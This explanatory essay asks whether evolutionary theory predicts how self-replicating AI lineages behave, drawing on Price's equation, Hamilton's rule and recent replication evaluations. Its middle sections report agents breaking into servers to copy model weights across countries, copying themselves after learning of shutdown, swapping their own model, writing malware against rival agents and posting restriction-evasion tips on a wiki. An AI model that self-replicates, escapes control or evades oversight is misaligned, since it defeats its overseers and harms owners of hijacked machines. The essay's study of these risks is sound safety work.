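# Can Evolutionary Theory Predict How Self-Replicating AI Lineages Behave and Whether They Would Keep Humans?

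## What is an AI lineage, and when can it evolve?

An AI lineage is a line of AI copies that descend from one another and share inherited traits. Those traits may lie in a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its responses), in written instructions, or in the recipe a company uses to train one model after another. Developers already make many copies of models, alter some and abandon those that do badly. If AI systems also begin to copy themselves and compete for computing power, they will resemble living populations closely enough for evolutionary theory to apply. Biologists, economists and AI researchers have therefore begun to ask how such lineages would behave after many generations, and whether they would keep humans.

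In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines", where he supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people for their existence. Lo and Zhao (2026) build a mathematical model to examine this conjecture in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They also cite a 1991 essay in which Farmer and Belin argued that artificial organisms would at first need humans in order to reproduce, but could later direct their own evolution. Farmer and Belin expected evolution to run far faster from that point than it does in biology, because the organisms would pass on what they had learned and design improvements instead of waiting for them to arise by chance.

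### The conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments, and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations. The population will change as long as all three hold.

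The principles do not require genes, and Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would also satisfy them. Selection does not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can eat, selection still favors the strain that divides faster, so cheap and plentiful computing power would not by itself end selection among AI variants.

Later authors found gaps in this recipe. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith reviewed them in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) and arrived at a tighter version, in which natural selection changes a population when its members vary, the variation causes some to reproduce at a higher rate, and offspring inherit the variation. For AI, it matters both how fast members reproduce and whether their variation causes the difference in rate.

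Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that always split in two, one every day and the other every second day. Each individual leaves two offspring, but the first type doubles daily while the second grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day. Fitness, the number of descendants that a variant leaves in a given environment, therefore has to be measured per unit of time. An agent that someone can duplicate in a minute has a large advantage over a model whose successor takes months to train, even if each leaves the same number of successors.

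The causal condition separates selection from accident and from hitchhiking. Suppose a model spreads because it writes good code, and it also happens to flatter its users. Flattery becomes more common by hitchhiking on coding ability, the trait that selection acted on. A trait's spread among AI systems therefore doesn't show by itself that the trait helps them spread.

### What counts as a population of AI systems

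How well AI meets the conditions depends on what one takes the population to be.

A set of weights can be copied almost perfectly, so a million running copies of one model have no differences for selection to act on and cannot evolve. Several distinct models can undergo selection, as people copy some and neglect others, but selection stops once the most-copied model has displaced the rest, and it can resume only if new variation arises.

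Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data, supplies variation. In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel matches Lewontin's other conditions to language models: a modified model keeps most of its parent's traits unless the fine-tuning overwrites them, and some models are copied far more than others. Downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, range from none to millions per model. Traits can also pass between models without any copying of weights. In distillation, developers train a new model on the outputs of an old one. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model with a liking for owls could transmit that liking to another model through training data consisting only of numbers.

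An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. Much of what distinguishes one agent from another may be in ordinary text files that hold its instructions, notes from earlier work and descriptions of skills it has picked up. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, tools and code among the things that agents could inherit, along with adapters, which are small add-ons to a model's weights. Two agents with identical weights may still belong to different lineages if their files have different ancestors. Variation arises easily because an agent can rewrite its own files during a task.

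Such rewriting differs from the blind mutation of textbook evolution. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, separate three modes of inheritance. In the Darwinian mode, individuals keep the behaviour they were born with, and the population adapts only through selection. In the Lamarckian mode, individuals learn and pass on what they learned. In the agent-directed mode, they also decide how many variants of themselves to produce, test them and keep the best. Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, in which AI agents modify their own code, evaluate the results and keep successful changes for later generations. In their model, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest, provided that learning works well enough. A purely Darwinian population can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the right behaviour is rare at the start.

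Godfrey-Smith's analysis suggests that evolutionary theory can still apply to AI that designs its own improvements, because the theory's conditions don't require variation to be random. Selection can act on directed variation too. But he concedes that selection may then explain less of the outcome. If every agent in a population independently works out the same improvement, the improvement spreads without any agent leaving more copies than another.

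Whole model families fit the conditions for evolution most loosely. A company may train each new model from scratch, passing on data, methods and staff habits but no weights. This is still a kind of heredity, since offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. But there are few families and their generations are long, so chance can have a large effect on how they change.

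### Replicators, carriers and goals

In each of these cases, something is copied repeatedly, and its differences from other versions are copied with it. The biologist Richard Dawkins called this a replicator and the body that houses it a vehicle. The philosopher David Hull preferred the term "interactor" for something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole and so makes some replicators multiply more than others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*. Here, "carrier" means either a vehicle or an interactor. In an AI agent, the replicator may be the weights, a memory file or a single sentence in that file, and the carrier is the running system.

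bturtel holds that the replicator in AI is never the whole model, only the traits and patterns of weights that make copying more likely. That is too strong for present practice. People copy weights as one file, so useful and harmful patterns travel together until someone fine-tunes, merges or distils the model.

The distinction between replicator and carrier matters because what helps one can harm the other. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle suppresses the normal one inside the cell, while cells that carry only the abnormal kind die. Selection among particles favours the abnormal kind, but selection among whole organisms works against it. A replicator that spreads by using a host's resources at the host's expense is a parasite. Parasites don't need to be intelligent. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre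 for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain but manipulates mammals that do. A meme, another of Dawkins's terms, is a unit of culture, such as a phrase or a belief, that passes from mind to mind or from model to model. Some memes are parasites, many are harmless, and some help their carriers.

A replicator does not have to be able to copy itself. Viruses evolve, yet they reproduce only with the machinery of a host cell, so AI's current dependence on people for chips, electricity and most of its copying does not rule out its evolution. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the microbiologist Paul Rainey argues that surroundings alone can impose reproduction and heredity on things that have neither. In his example, microbes in a pond form mats around separate reeds. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells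 from another mat drift over and settle the vacant reed. The new mat resembles the one its founders came from, so mats have parents and offspring even though no mat has any means of reproducing. Rainey writes that reproduction in AI devices requires only the transfer of algorithms from an old device to a new one, and his argument holds whether people or the devices make the transfer.

A lineage does not need to want descendants either. Fitness is a count of descendants, whether or not anything aims to produce them. Lewontin reports experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues with bare RNA molecules in a test tube, supplied with building blocks and a copying enzyme. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant was fitter only when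 the chemical was present, and the molecules had no goals in either case. Similarly, an AI system with no interest in its own survival may leave thousands of copies because customers like it, while a system bent on copying itself may leave none because its operators notice and delete it. Some authors predict that selection or deliberate planning will nonetheless lead AI systems towards lineage maximisation, meaning that they would behave as if their aim were the long-run growth of their own lineage. That prediction needs a separate argument, because it does not follow from the definition of fitness.

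### Selection against faulty copying

The geneticist George Price found an equation that divides any evolutionary change into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly simplified, it reads:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is the value of some trait in each parent, and $\Delta \bar z$ is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, $w$, is a parent's number of descendants divided by the population average. The covariance measures how much the trait and fitness vary together, which is the effect of selection. In the last term, $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The term averages this difference over all parents, weighted by fitness, and Gardner calls it transmission.

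Suppose half the agents in a population have a certain habit ($z = 1$) and half do not ($z = 0$). Agents without the habit leave 1.0 copies each, and agents with it leave 1.2. The population average is 1.1, so the relative fitnesses are 0.909 and 1.091. The covariance between relative fitness and $z$ is 0.045, so if every copy is faithful, the share of agents with the habit rises from 50% to 54.5%.

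If a tenth of the copies made from agents with the habit lose it, the covariance stays the same, but the transmission term becomes 0.5 × 1.091 × (−0.1), or about −0.055. The two terms add up to about −0.009, so the share falls to 49.1%. The habit is as advantageous as before, but the loss from imperfect heredity outweighs the gain from selection. If the same numbers hold in every generation, the share drifts down to 40%, where gain and loss cancel. If more than one in six of these copies lost the habit, it would eventually disappear.

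Godfrey-Smith discusses a purer case from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Twelve individuals have a strongly heritable trait that goes with higher fitness, but a slight downward bias in inheritance keeps the population exactly as it was. Showing that AI systems vary, inherit and differ in success is therefore not enough to show that they will evolve. The size of the copying losses also matters, and it will differ between weights, which copy exactly, and a habit recorded in a memory file that the agent condenses every week. Developers can also influence what is passed on. A company that retrains every new model against some behaviour changes the last term of the equation, and may hold the behaviour down even while selection favours it.

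The equation cannot make forecasts, because it follows from definitions alone. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner answers that a completely general definition of selection is worth having, and that predictions need a further model with assumptions about the particular case. For AI lineages, those assumptions would have to include fitnesses in environments that nobody has yet observed.

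### Who does the selecting

How an AI lineage evolves therefore depends largely on where its fitness differences come from. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules or deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control which systems get copied, much as farmers do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems multiply without human control, and selection comes from the open environment. The paper warns of harm to humans mainly in the ecosystem scenario, though it says breeding can go wrong too.

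Both scenarios involve evolution in the full sense. As Godfrey-Smith remarks, biologists see no theoretical importance in the distinction between natural and artificial selection, and dogs evolved under selection by breeders. Real cases may fall between the two scenarios. People choose each model they download from a public repository, but nobody sets the criterion by which models succeed overall. Rana and Singh object that regulators cannot use the distinction between the scenarios until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They want assessors to ask whether any deployed system can create new instances of itself, what persists from one instance to the next, how that varies, what selects among the variants, and what access the system has to the outside world. Self-copying alone does not answer these questions. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues themselves say that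 the self-copying seen so far is not yet a consequence of evolution, although it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

Arguments on this subject tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether AI lineages will evolve, which depends on facts about copying, variation and control, many of which people can check. The second is what evolution would produce. That depends on which variants leave more descendants in a given environment, which can remain unknown even when a population meets all of Lewontin's conditions. The third is what the outcome would mean for humans. Fitness alone doesn't determine this, because a variant that earns its computing power by serving customers may be as fit as one that steals it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whose commentary prompted the reply, agrees with Müller and colleagues that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but he thinks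 they overstate how close it is.

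## Do today's AI systems copy themselves, vary and compete?

There is good evidence that today's AI systems can copy themselves in tests, but only patchy evidence that some of them change in ways their copies would inherit. The evidence for selection is very thin, and nobody appears to have shown that inherited differences determine which copies persist outside a laboratory.

### Copying a whole model

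The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests the abilities an agent would need to replicate on the open internet: obtaining its own weights, acquiring money or computing power, installing itself on new machines and staying there without humans regaining control. Its 20 families of tasks range from signing up for a cloud service to building a copy that can build another. A model passed a task if any of ten attempts succeeded. The best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions counted. All seven failed an identity check like those banks use.

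A model that fails a necessary step in such a test probably can't replicate, but one that passes every step separately may still fail to complete them in sequence. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best success rate on those 11 rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, though models were still weak at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

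*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole sequence with 32 agents, each built around a different model with public weights. The researchers told each agent to replicate itself as a new running instance and gave it login details for a target machine, but no list of steps. They also deliberately left some necessary software out of the installation list. A trial succeeded if the model and the program that ran it as an agent were both working on the target machine and responded to a greeting. Each agent had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. The best two succeeded in seven of their ten trials each. An agent whose model had only about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three.

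These agents had permission to use the target machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested agents without that permission. The agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server before copying a model, its software and its instructions onto it. A run counted as a success if the new copy responded to requests. The table shows results for the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

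| Model that did the copying | Weights it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 (0%) |
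| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 measures its skill at copying another model rather than itself. The weights of Claude and GPT sit on their companies' servers, where the models can't reach them, so the researchers had these models install a copy of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The copy belongs to Qwen's lineage, and Claude's role is closer to that of a host cell that copies a virus.

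Copies of Qwen could also make further copies. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single prompt. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. The researchers then stopped it. In a separate series with the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19% in the first generation, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. Each generation faced a different target, so the rate may have fallen because the targets were harder, not because the copies were worse than the original.

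A lineage grows only if each copy leaves, on average, more than one working copy before someone shuts it down. At a success rate of 33%, this takes more than three attempts per copy, and at 6% it takes about 17. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so time would probably not be the main obstacle. Air and colleagues expect the bottleneck to be finding machines with the expensive graphics processors large models need that an agent can also reach and break into. Each of their target machines had one easy weakness and none of the usual defences, and the prompt told the agent where to look.

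Expensive processors may not remain necessary for self-replication. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report tests at Anthropic on cheap household devices such as off-brand TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process. These tests were simplified too, and the researchers had removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

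Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think such a replicator might take days to double in number. That is slow for malicious software, but a lineage that doubled every three days would have about a thousand members after a month if nothing stopped it.

The newest commercial models are also better at the break-in step. In its system card (the safety document published with a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

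In the main experiments, people told the models to copy themselves. As of December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. But researchers can provoke attempts. Pan and colleagues describe cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down, then copied itself without explicit instructions. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which over half of the tested models attempted replication when they controlled a server cluster and came under operational pressure.

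Who first tells an AI system to replicate may matter little for evolution. In the run across four machines, each copy passed the original prompt on to the next, so the copies inherited the instruction to replicate and none had to come up with it.

### Agents that consist of a few text files

OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, became popular in early 2026. Anyone can download it, so a handful of text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes the most important file, SOUL.md, which sets out the agent's personality, values and way of communicating. The agent reads it at the start of every session. Other files hold the agent's memory.

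These files come to about 50 kilobytes. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much. To copy itself, an OpenClaw agent only has to rent or borrow a server, install the public software, upload its files and start the program. An agent that already has its owner's login for a cloud service could do this while the owner sleeps. The new copy can send its requests to the same commercial model as the old one, so the agent doesn't need to steal any weights. Some writers call agents that spread this way "personality self-replicators".

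Pan and colleagues would not count this as self-replication. They left out commercial models because a copy that relies on a company's server stops working when the company switches the server off. That rule makes sense for measuring whether an AI system can escape control, but it is too strict for deciding whether something can evolve, since viruses evolve even though they rely on host cells to copy themselves.

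This dependence makes such agents easier to stop. A hosting company can shut down the server, the model's provider can block the requests, and a payment company can cut off the money. Finding the agent may be harder, because from outside it looks like any other web application that sends requests to a language model. It may also move to another provider. Free hosting exists, and some agents have earned money, although many attempts to earn it fail. If such agents come to run well on open models that they install themselves, they will no longer need a commercial provider, but they will need the large files and powerful machines that slow down the copying of weights.

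Such agents would probably do less damage than an advanced model that had escaped with its own weights. They are more like computer viruses, and the likely harms are scams, spam and stolen computing power. But they could appear earlier, because current models can easily do the copying.

### What copies inherit

Copies of weights are normally exact, and the copies in the experiment by Air and colleagues had the same weights and basic instructions. They differed in how the parent had set them up, including the transfer method, folder locations, start-up scripts and configuration formats. These differences could affect how well a copy works or how easily a defender detects it. It isn't clear that they would last, because each parent chose its own way of setting up its offspring. If a copy with an unusual start-up script gives its offspring an ordinary one, the variation disappears after a generation.

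In some runs, most often with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent on its own initiative downloaded the model from a public website instead of transferring the weights from the machine it was on. This shortcut is practical, but the offspring would lack any changes the parent had made to its weights through further training. A lineage that reproduced this way could evolve only through changes to its other files.

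An agent's text files are a better place to look for inherited variation. According to Bau Lab, its OpenClaw agents install tools they need, fix bugs and write down what they learn. Any later copy of an agent's files will include those notes. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run. In both cases the agent acquires traits while running and could pass them on. An agent also tends to keep working when a sentence in its files changes, so a lineage of text files can tolerate considerable variation.

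An agent's underlying model can also change. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that the testing lab Irregular saw an agent replace its own model without anyone telling it to. After such a switch, the agent may behave quite differently even though its files are identical. Its text and its weights then have separate lines of descent, and an observer who tracked only the text or only the weights would misjudge what the agent had inherited.

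Ordinary agent software therefore meets the conditions for variation and heredity, but no one has measured how much of each change survives repeated copying. Measuring this would require letting agents copy their files over many generations, and the result would supply the transmission term of the Price equation.

### Competition and selection

Most replication experiments are capability tests. Pan and colleagues reset their machines before every trial, so no trial could affect the next. Such a test can show that a parent can produce an offspring, but not that selection is acting on a population. Air and colleagues came closer with a chain of three successive copies, but selection could not act on it because there were no competing lines.

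Their figures suggest that selection could act on a model's tendency to refuse. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first target. Anyone with the weights of an open model can remove this tendency by fine-tuning. If someone did so, and the altered model succeeded as often in the runs that the original refused as in the others, it would make about 2.6 times as many copies in the same number of runs. Those copies would inherit the change through their weights. The experiment included no such variant, so this is only a calculation. Outside the experiment, however, a variant that refuses risky tasks might escape notice for longer.

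AI agents can compete for machines. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a simulated test, published in 2026, in which several agents worked on one virtual machine without knowing of each other. Each had been told to translate the same software from Python into a different programming language. When they noticed conflicting activity, they began to disable each other's user accounts and stop each other's processes, and within four hours they had written self-replicating malware to use against their rivals. The agents competed for a limited resource, but this is not yet selection between lineages, because the malware copied itself while the agents did not, and the agents differed in their assigned task, which is not an inherited trait.

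In one incident outside the laboratory, AI agents left messages that at least outlasted the individual agents. From May 11 to July 2, 2026, agents run by OpenAI used DseWiki, an obscure German-language wiki about programming, as a bulletin board, leaving other agents answers and tips on evading restrictions. TechSpot reports that outside researchers discovered this in late August and catalogued 14,666 edits under 3,103 agent names. Fortune (2026) later reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites.

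The agents on the wiki were not copying themselves. If anything was replicating, it was the text. This could be called selection if some tips spread to more pages than others because of their content, and if later agents copied them with their differences intact. The catalogue of edits may be detailed enough to check this. So far, it shows that agents can leave usable information for other agents in a public place for weeks before anyone notices, which would help a lineage of text survive.

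Selection by humans is much easier to find, for example in developers' tests and users' downloads. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a high benchmark score makes a self-modified agent more likely to become a parent. Chatbot personas that spread through their users are a less controlled case, though people still do much of the copying. All of these can produce evolution, but none shows that AI copies have multiplied without human help and that the better replicators have displaced the others.

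To show that, researchers would need to know which copy descended from which, how the copies differed and how many working descendants each one left. They would also have to rule out luck, such as a copy surviving because an owner forgot about an unused server.

### Thresholds for evolvability

Air and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication a smaller role in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once listed autonomous replication as a reason to apply stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

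Rana and Singh would give it a larger role, as part of a wider test of whether a system can evolve. They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records listing the prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models and deployment settings behind each version. A developer could release an agent only if it did not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and if it ran in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. Each variant would carry a signature that the developer could revoke. They also want independent logs of high-risk actions and shutdown tests with criteria fixed in advance.

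An OpenClaw agent on a rented server is a good case for trying out Rana and Singh's assessment, which begins with the creation of new instances. Bau Lab started its agents with a tool that needs only a single command, and an agent with the right login could presumably run that command itself. The agent also has persistent traits, since it rereads its identity and memory files each session, and a source of variation, since it edits its files as it works. It can reach the outside world through whatever its owner allows, which may include a browser, a command line and an email account.

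It is less certain whether these agents meet the remaining condition, selection. Owners presumably keep useful agents and delete the rest, which counts as a selection pressure under Rana and Singh's broad definition. There is no good evidence yet that OpenClaw agents differ in how well they survive without their owners' support. On this assessment, such an agent has most of the properties needed for evolution, but whether those properties together produce it depends on the owner's choices.

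OpenClaw would do badly on Rana and Singh's conditions for release. It offers a sandbox, but an owner can give an agent cloud credentials and let it work unsupervised. Since the software is open and the files are plain text, no central party can revoke every variant. The conditions also require developers to keep lineage records, but a user may write an OpenClaw agent's identity file and the agent may rewrite it the next day. The conditions suit a company that sells a finished agent better than they suit software that anyone can download and alter.

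Their thresholds are also pass-or-fail conditions without numbers. OpenClaw suggests that regulators would need numbers, because many ordinary agents have memory, edit their own files and use the internet. One candidate is the average number of working copies that an instance makes, without human help, before it stops running. If that average is below one, the lineage dies out unless people keep restarting it. Another is the share of an agent's changes that remain after, say, ten rounds of copying. Testers could estimate both in a closed environment, although the accuracy of the first estimate would depend heavily on how well that environment matched the defences and the supply of vulnerable machines outside.

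## Would evolved agents pursue the success of their own lineage?

Fitness is a count of descendants, not a goal, so it takes a further argument to show that selection would produce AI agents that try to spread by gathering resources for their own kind and resisting anything that would end their lineage. Most biologists who study how animals come to look designed accept a weaker claim, that selection produces organisms that act as if they were pursuing reproductive success.

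### Organisms as if they had goals

Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid. A biologist may say they do this because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher Samir Okasha points out that a bee's nervous system is too simple for it to want this, and that its hormones drive the behaviour. The "goal" is shorthand for the behaviour's evolutionary function, not its immediate cause.

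Okasha still defends the shorthand. Describing an organism as an agent with a goal implies that its traits evolved to serve the same end, because a goal belongs to the whole organism, while a function belongs to a single trait. He calls this unity of purpose, and it sometimes fails. Some male fruit flies carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm bearing a Y chromosome. This benefits the X chromosome but leaves the flies with far fewer sperm. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs this to complete its life cycle.

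Unity of purpose may fail more often in AI agents, because an agent's weights and text files can have separate lines of descent. For example, a passage in a memory file might lead agents to post it on public websites, where other agents pick it up. The passage could spread even if owners deleted every agent that posted it, so the agents' own reproduction would not explain why they post it.

Even a unified organism can't be maximising its own number of offspring, since many worker insects have none. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 that organisms should appear to maximise their inclusive fitness. An individual's inclusive fitness is the number of offspring it would have without its neighbours' help or harm, plus its own effect on each neighbour's number of offspring, weighted by how closely the two are related.

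Hamilton's rule for when selection favours helping follows from the Price equation. Let $z$ be the amount of help an agent gives and $z'$ the amount its partner gives. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, model the agent's number of descendants, $w$, as a departure from the population average. In slightly different notation:

$$w - \bar w = -c\,(z - \bar z) + b\,(z' - \bar z) + \varepsilon$$

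A unit of help costs the giver $c$ descendants and brings the receiver $b$, while $\varepsilon$ covers everything unrelated to helping. The effect of selection depends on the covariance between fitness and the trait:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = -c\,\mathrm{Var}(z) + b\,\mathrm{Cov}(z',z) = (rb - c)\,\mathrm{Var}(z), \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z',z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

If agents differ in how much they help, the variance is positive, so when copying is faithful, helping spreads if $rb > c$, which is Hamilton's rule. Relatedness, $r$, measures how much more alike two partners are than two random members of the population. It is 0 for random partners, one half for full siblings and 1 for clones. If an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more, then $rb$ is 1.5 and $c$ is 1, so selection favours the sacrifice.

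The rule is useful because it requires little information. Levin and Grafen (2019) explain in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* that a biologist can predict how much food a cub should leave for its sibling without knowing which genes are involved. But the simple rule assumes that the effects of different individuals add together. If two hunters together catch more than twice what one catches alone, it is unclear how much of the surplus to credit to each, and simple versions of the calculation can give the wrong answer. AI agents that work in teams would often break this assumption.

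Biologists also still disagree about what organisms appear to maximise. Fromhage and colleagues want to replace inclusive fitness with a measure that also counts the help an individual receives, but Wild and West reply that this measure doesn't by itself predict the direction of selection. According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha concludes more generally that no theory justifies the claim that natural selection always maximises fitness, so biologists have to defend it with evidence. They have a great deal of evidence for animals but none yet for AI lineages.

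### Past adaptations in new surroundings

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, reject the idea that organisms strive for fitness, which they say confuses the process of evolution with the psychology of the creatures it produces. Selection shaped an animal's traits in past environments, without foresight, and its behaviour still helps it reproduce only because the present resembles the past in the ways that matter. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes them as saying that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". As an example, the wiki notes that people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins do not begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

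Contraception is the best-known test case. For most of human history, sexual desire was enough to produce children, whether or not anyone wanted them. Contraception broke that link, but the desire remained. If people maximised their fitness, they would use contraception only when it led to more surviving descendants, and men would compete to donate to sperm banks. An essay in Discover magazine adds that people adopt unrelated children, take vows of celibacy and watch pornography when they could be looking for a mate.

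Having fewer children may be consistent with maximising fitness, because parents can look after each one better and may end up with more grandchildren. That could explain some family planning, but not why healthy people choose to have no children. Helping relatives doesn't explain much of this either, because by Hamilton's rule, someone who gives up two children would have to help their siblings raise more than four extra ones.

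Another possible defence, that "executing adaptations" and "maximising fitness" describe the same thing at two levels, is weak because human desires don't include a check on whether an action increases fitness. This is why contraception could separate sex from reproduction so easily. A chess program also only executes instructions, but those instructions compare positions by how good they are for winning. People can therefore predict its moves well by assuming that it is trying to win, and it still plays to win when its opponent does something new.

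The human case may be a poor guide to AI lineages. Tooby and Cosmides describe natural selection as the only known source of complex functional design "aside from intelligent manufacture", and AI systems are manufactured. An agent newly released into open competition would have the habits its developers trained into it, such as finishing tasks and pleasing users, and perhaps no adaptations for spreading.

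Evolved habits could also adapt to new conditions much faster than in humans. At an hour per generation, the slow end of what Air and colleagues measured, a lineage that kept finding machines could pass through a thousand generations in six weeks, while a thousand human generations take more than 25,000 years.

Finally, our ancestors could not have inherited an explicit goal of spreading their genes, because they did not know that genes existed. Language models are trained on text about evolution, and an agent can pass on a goal as a line of text, as the copies of Qwen did with their instruction to replicate. A single edit to a file could therefore give a lineage the goal of its own growth. The edit might help the agent find new machines, or it might alarm an owner who reads the file, so it would not necessarily spread. Still, an explicit reproductive goal is much more likely to arise in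 an AI lineage than in early humans.

### When identical copies conflict

Identical copies have a relatedness of 1, so selection favours a copy giving up one descendant whenever this brings other copies more than one. This suggests that they might have no reason to fight.

But relatedness depends on who else is in the population. If agents meet at random and help whoever they meet, relatedness is zero even when there are many identical copies, because a rival is as likely as a copy to receive the help. If every agent in the population is identical, the variance in the formula is zero and relatedness is undefined.

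Copies may also compete with each other for space. Wild and West discuss a species whose young either stay in the group where they were born or leave. Leaving frees a place for a relative, but those that leave die on the way with probability $\mu$. If each group descends from a single asexual parent, its young are clones, and the gain to the clones balances the cost of leaving when each leaves with probability $1/(1+\mu)$. So even if half of those who leave die, selection favours a two-thirds chance of leaving. Similarly, if copies of an agent were crowded onto one server, a copy that moved to a riskier machine could help the lineage even if staying would have been safer for that copy.

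The relatedness of two agents can also depend on which part of them carries a trait. If they have the same weights but different memory files, their relatedness is 1 for any trait that depends only on the weights, but it may be zero for a habit recorded in the files. Selection on the weights could then favour cooperation while selection on the files favoured conflict. Wilson describes something similar in red fire ants, where workers with one variant of a gene kill queens that lack it, probably recognising them by smell. A passage of text could have the same effect if it led agents to help others that displayed it and sabotage those that didn't, whatever their weights.

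Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers when copies of a brain emulation would sacrifice themselves for each other. A brain emulation is a program that imitates a person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman expects competition to favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to die for the group's aims.

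The advantage comes from being able to copy and delete emulations freely. A superorganism could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy of that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold, since the copies would never work while tired. A superorganism could also try out teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the copies that learned best. Cheap copying would push wages down until they barely covered the cost of hardware. Even a modest productivity advantage would then allow a superorganism to outbid emulations that refused to be deleted.

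Having the same memories doesn't make a copy willing to die. Shulman distinguishes between an emulation's copy-descendants, which are made from it, and its copy-siblings, which are made from the same ancestor. An emulation may see its descendants as its own future but its siblings as other people. If only one machine is available, two copies that each want to go on living have incompatible aims despite having the same psychology. A selfish emulation can still produce copies that care about each other. If A makes B and C and cares about both equally, A will want them to care about each other and may train them to do so.

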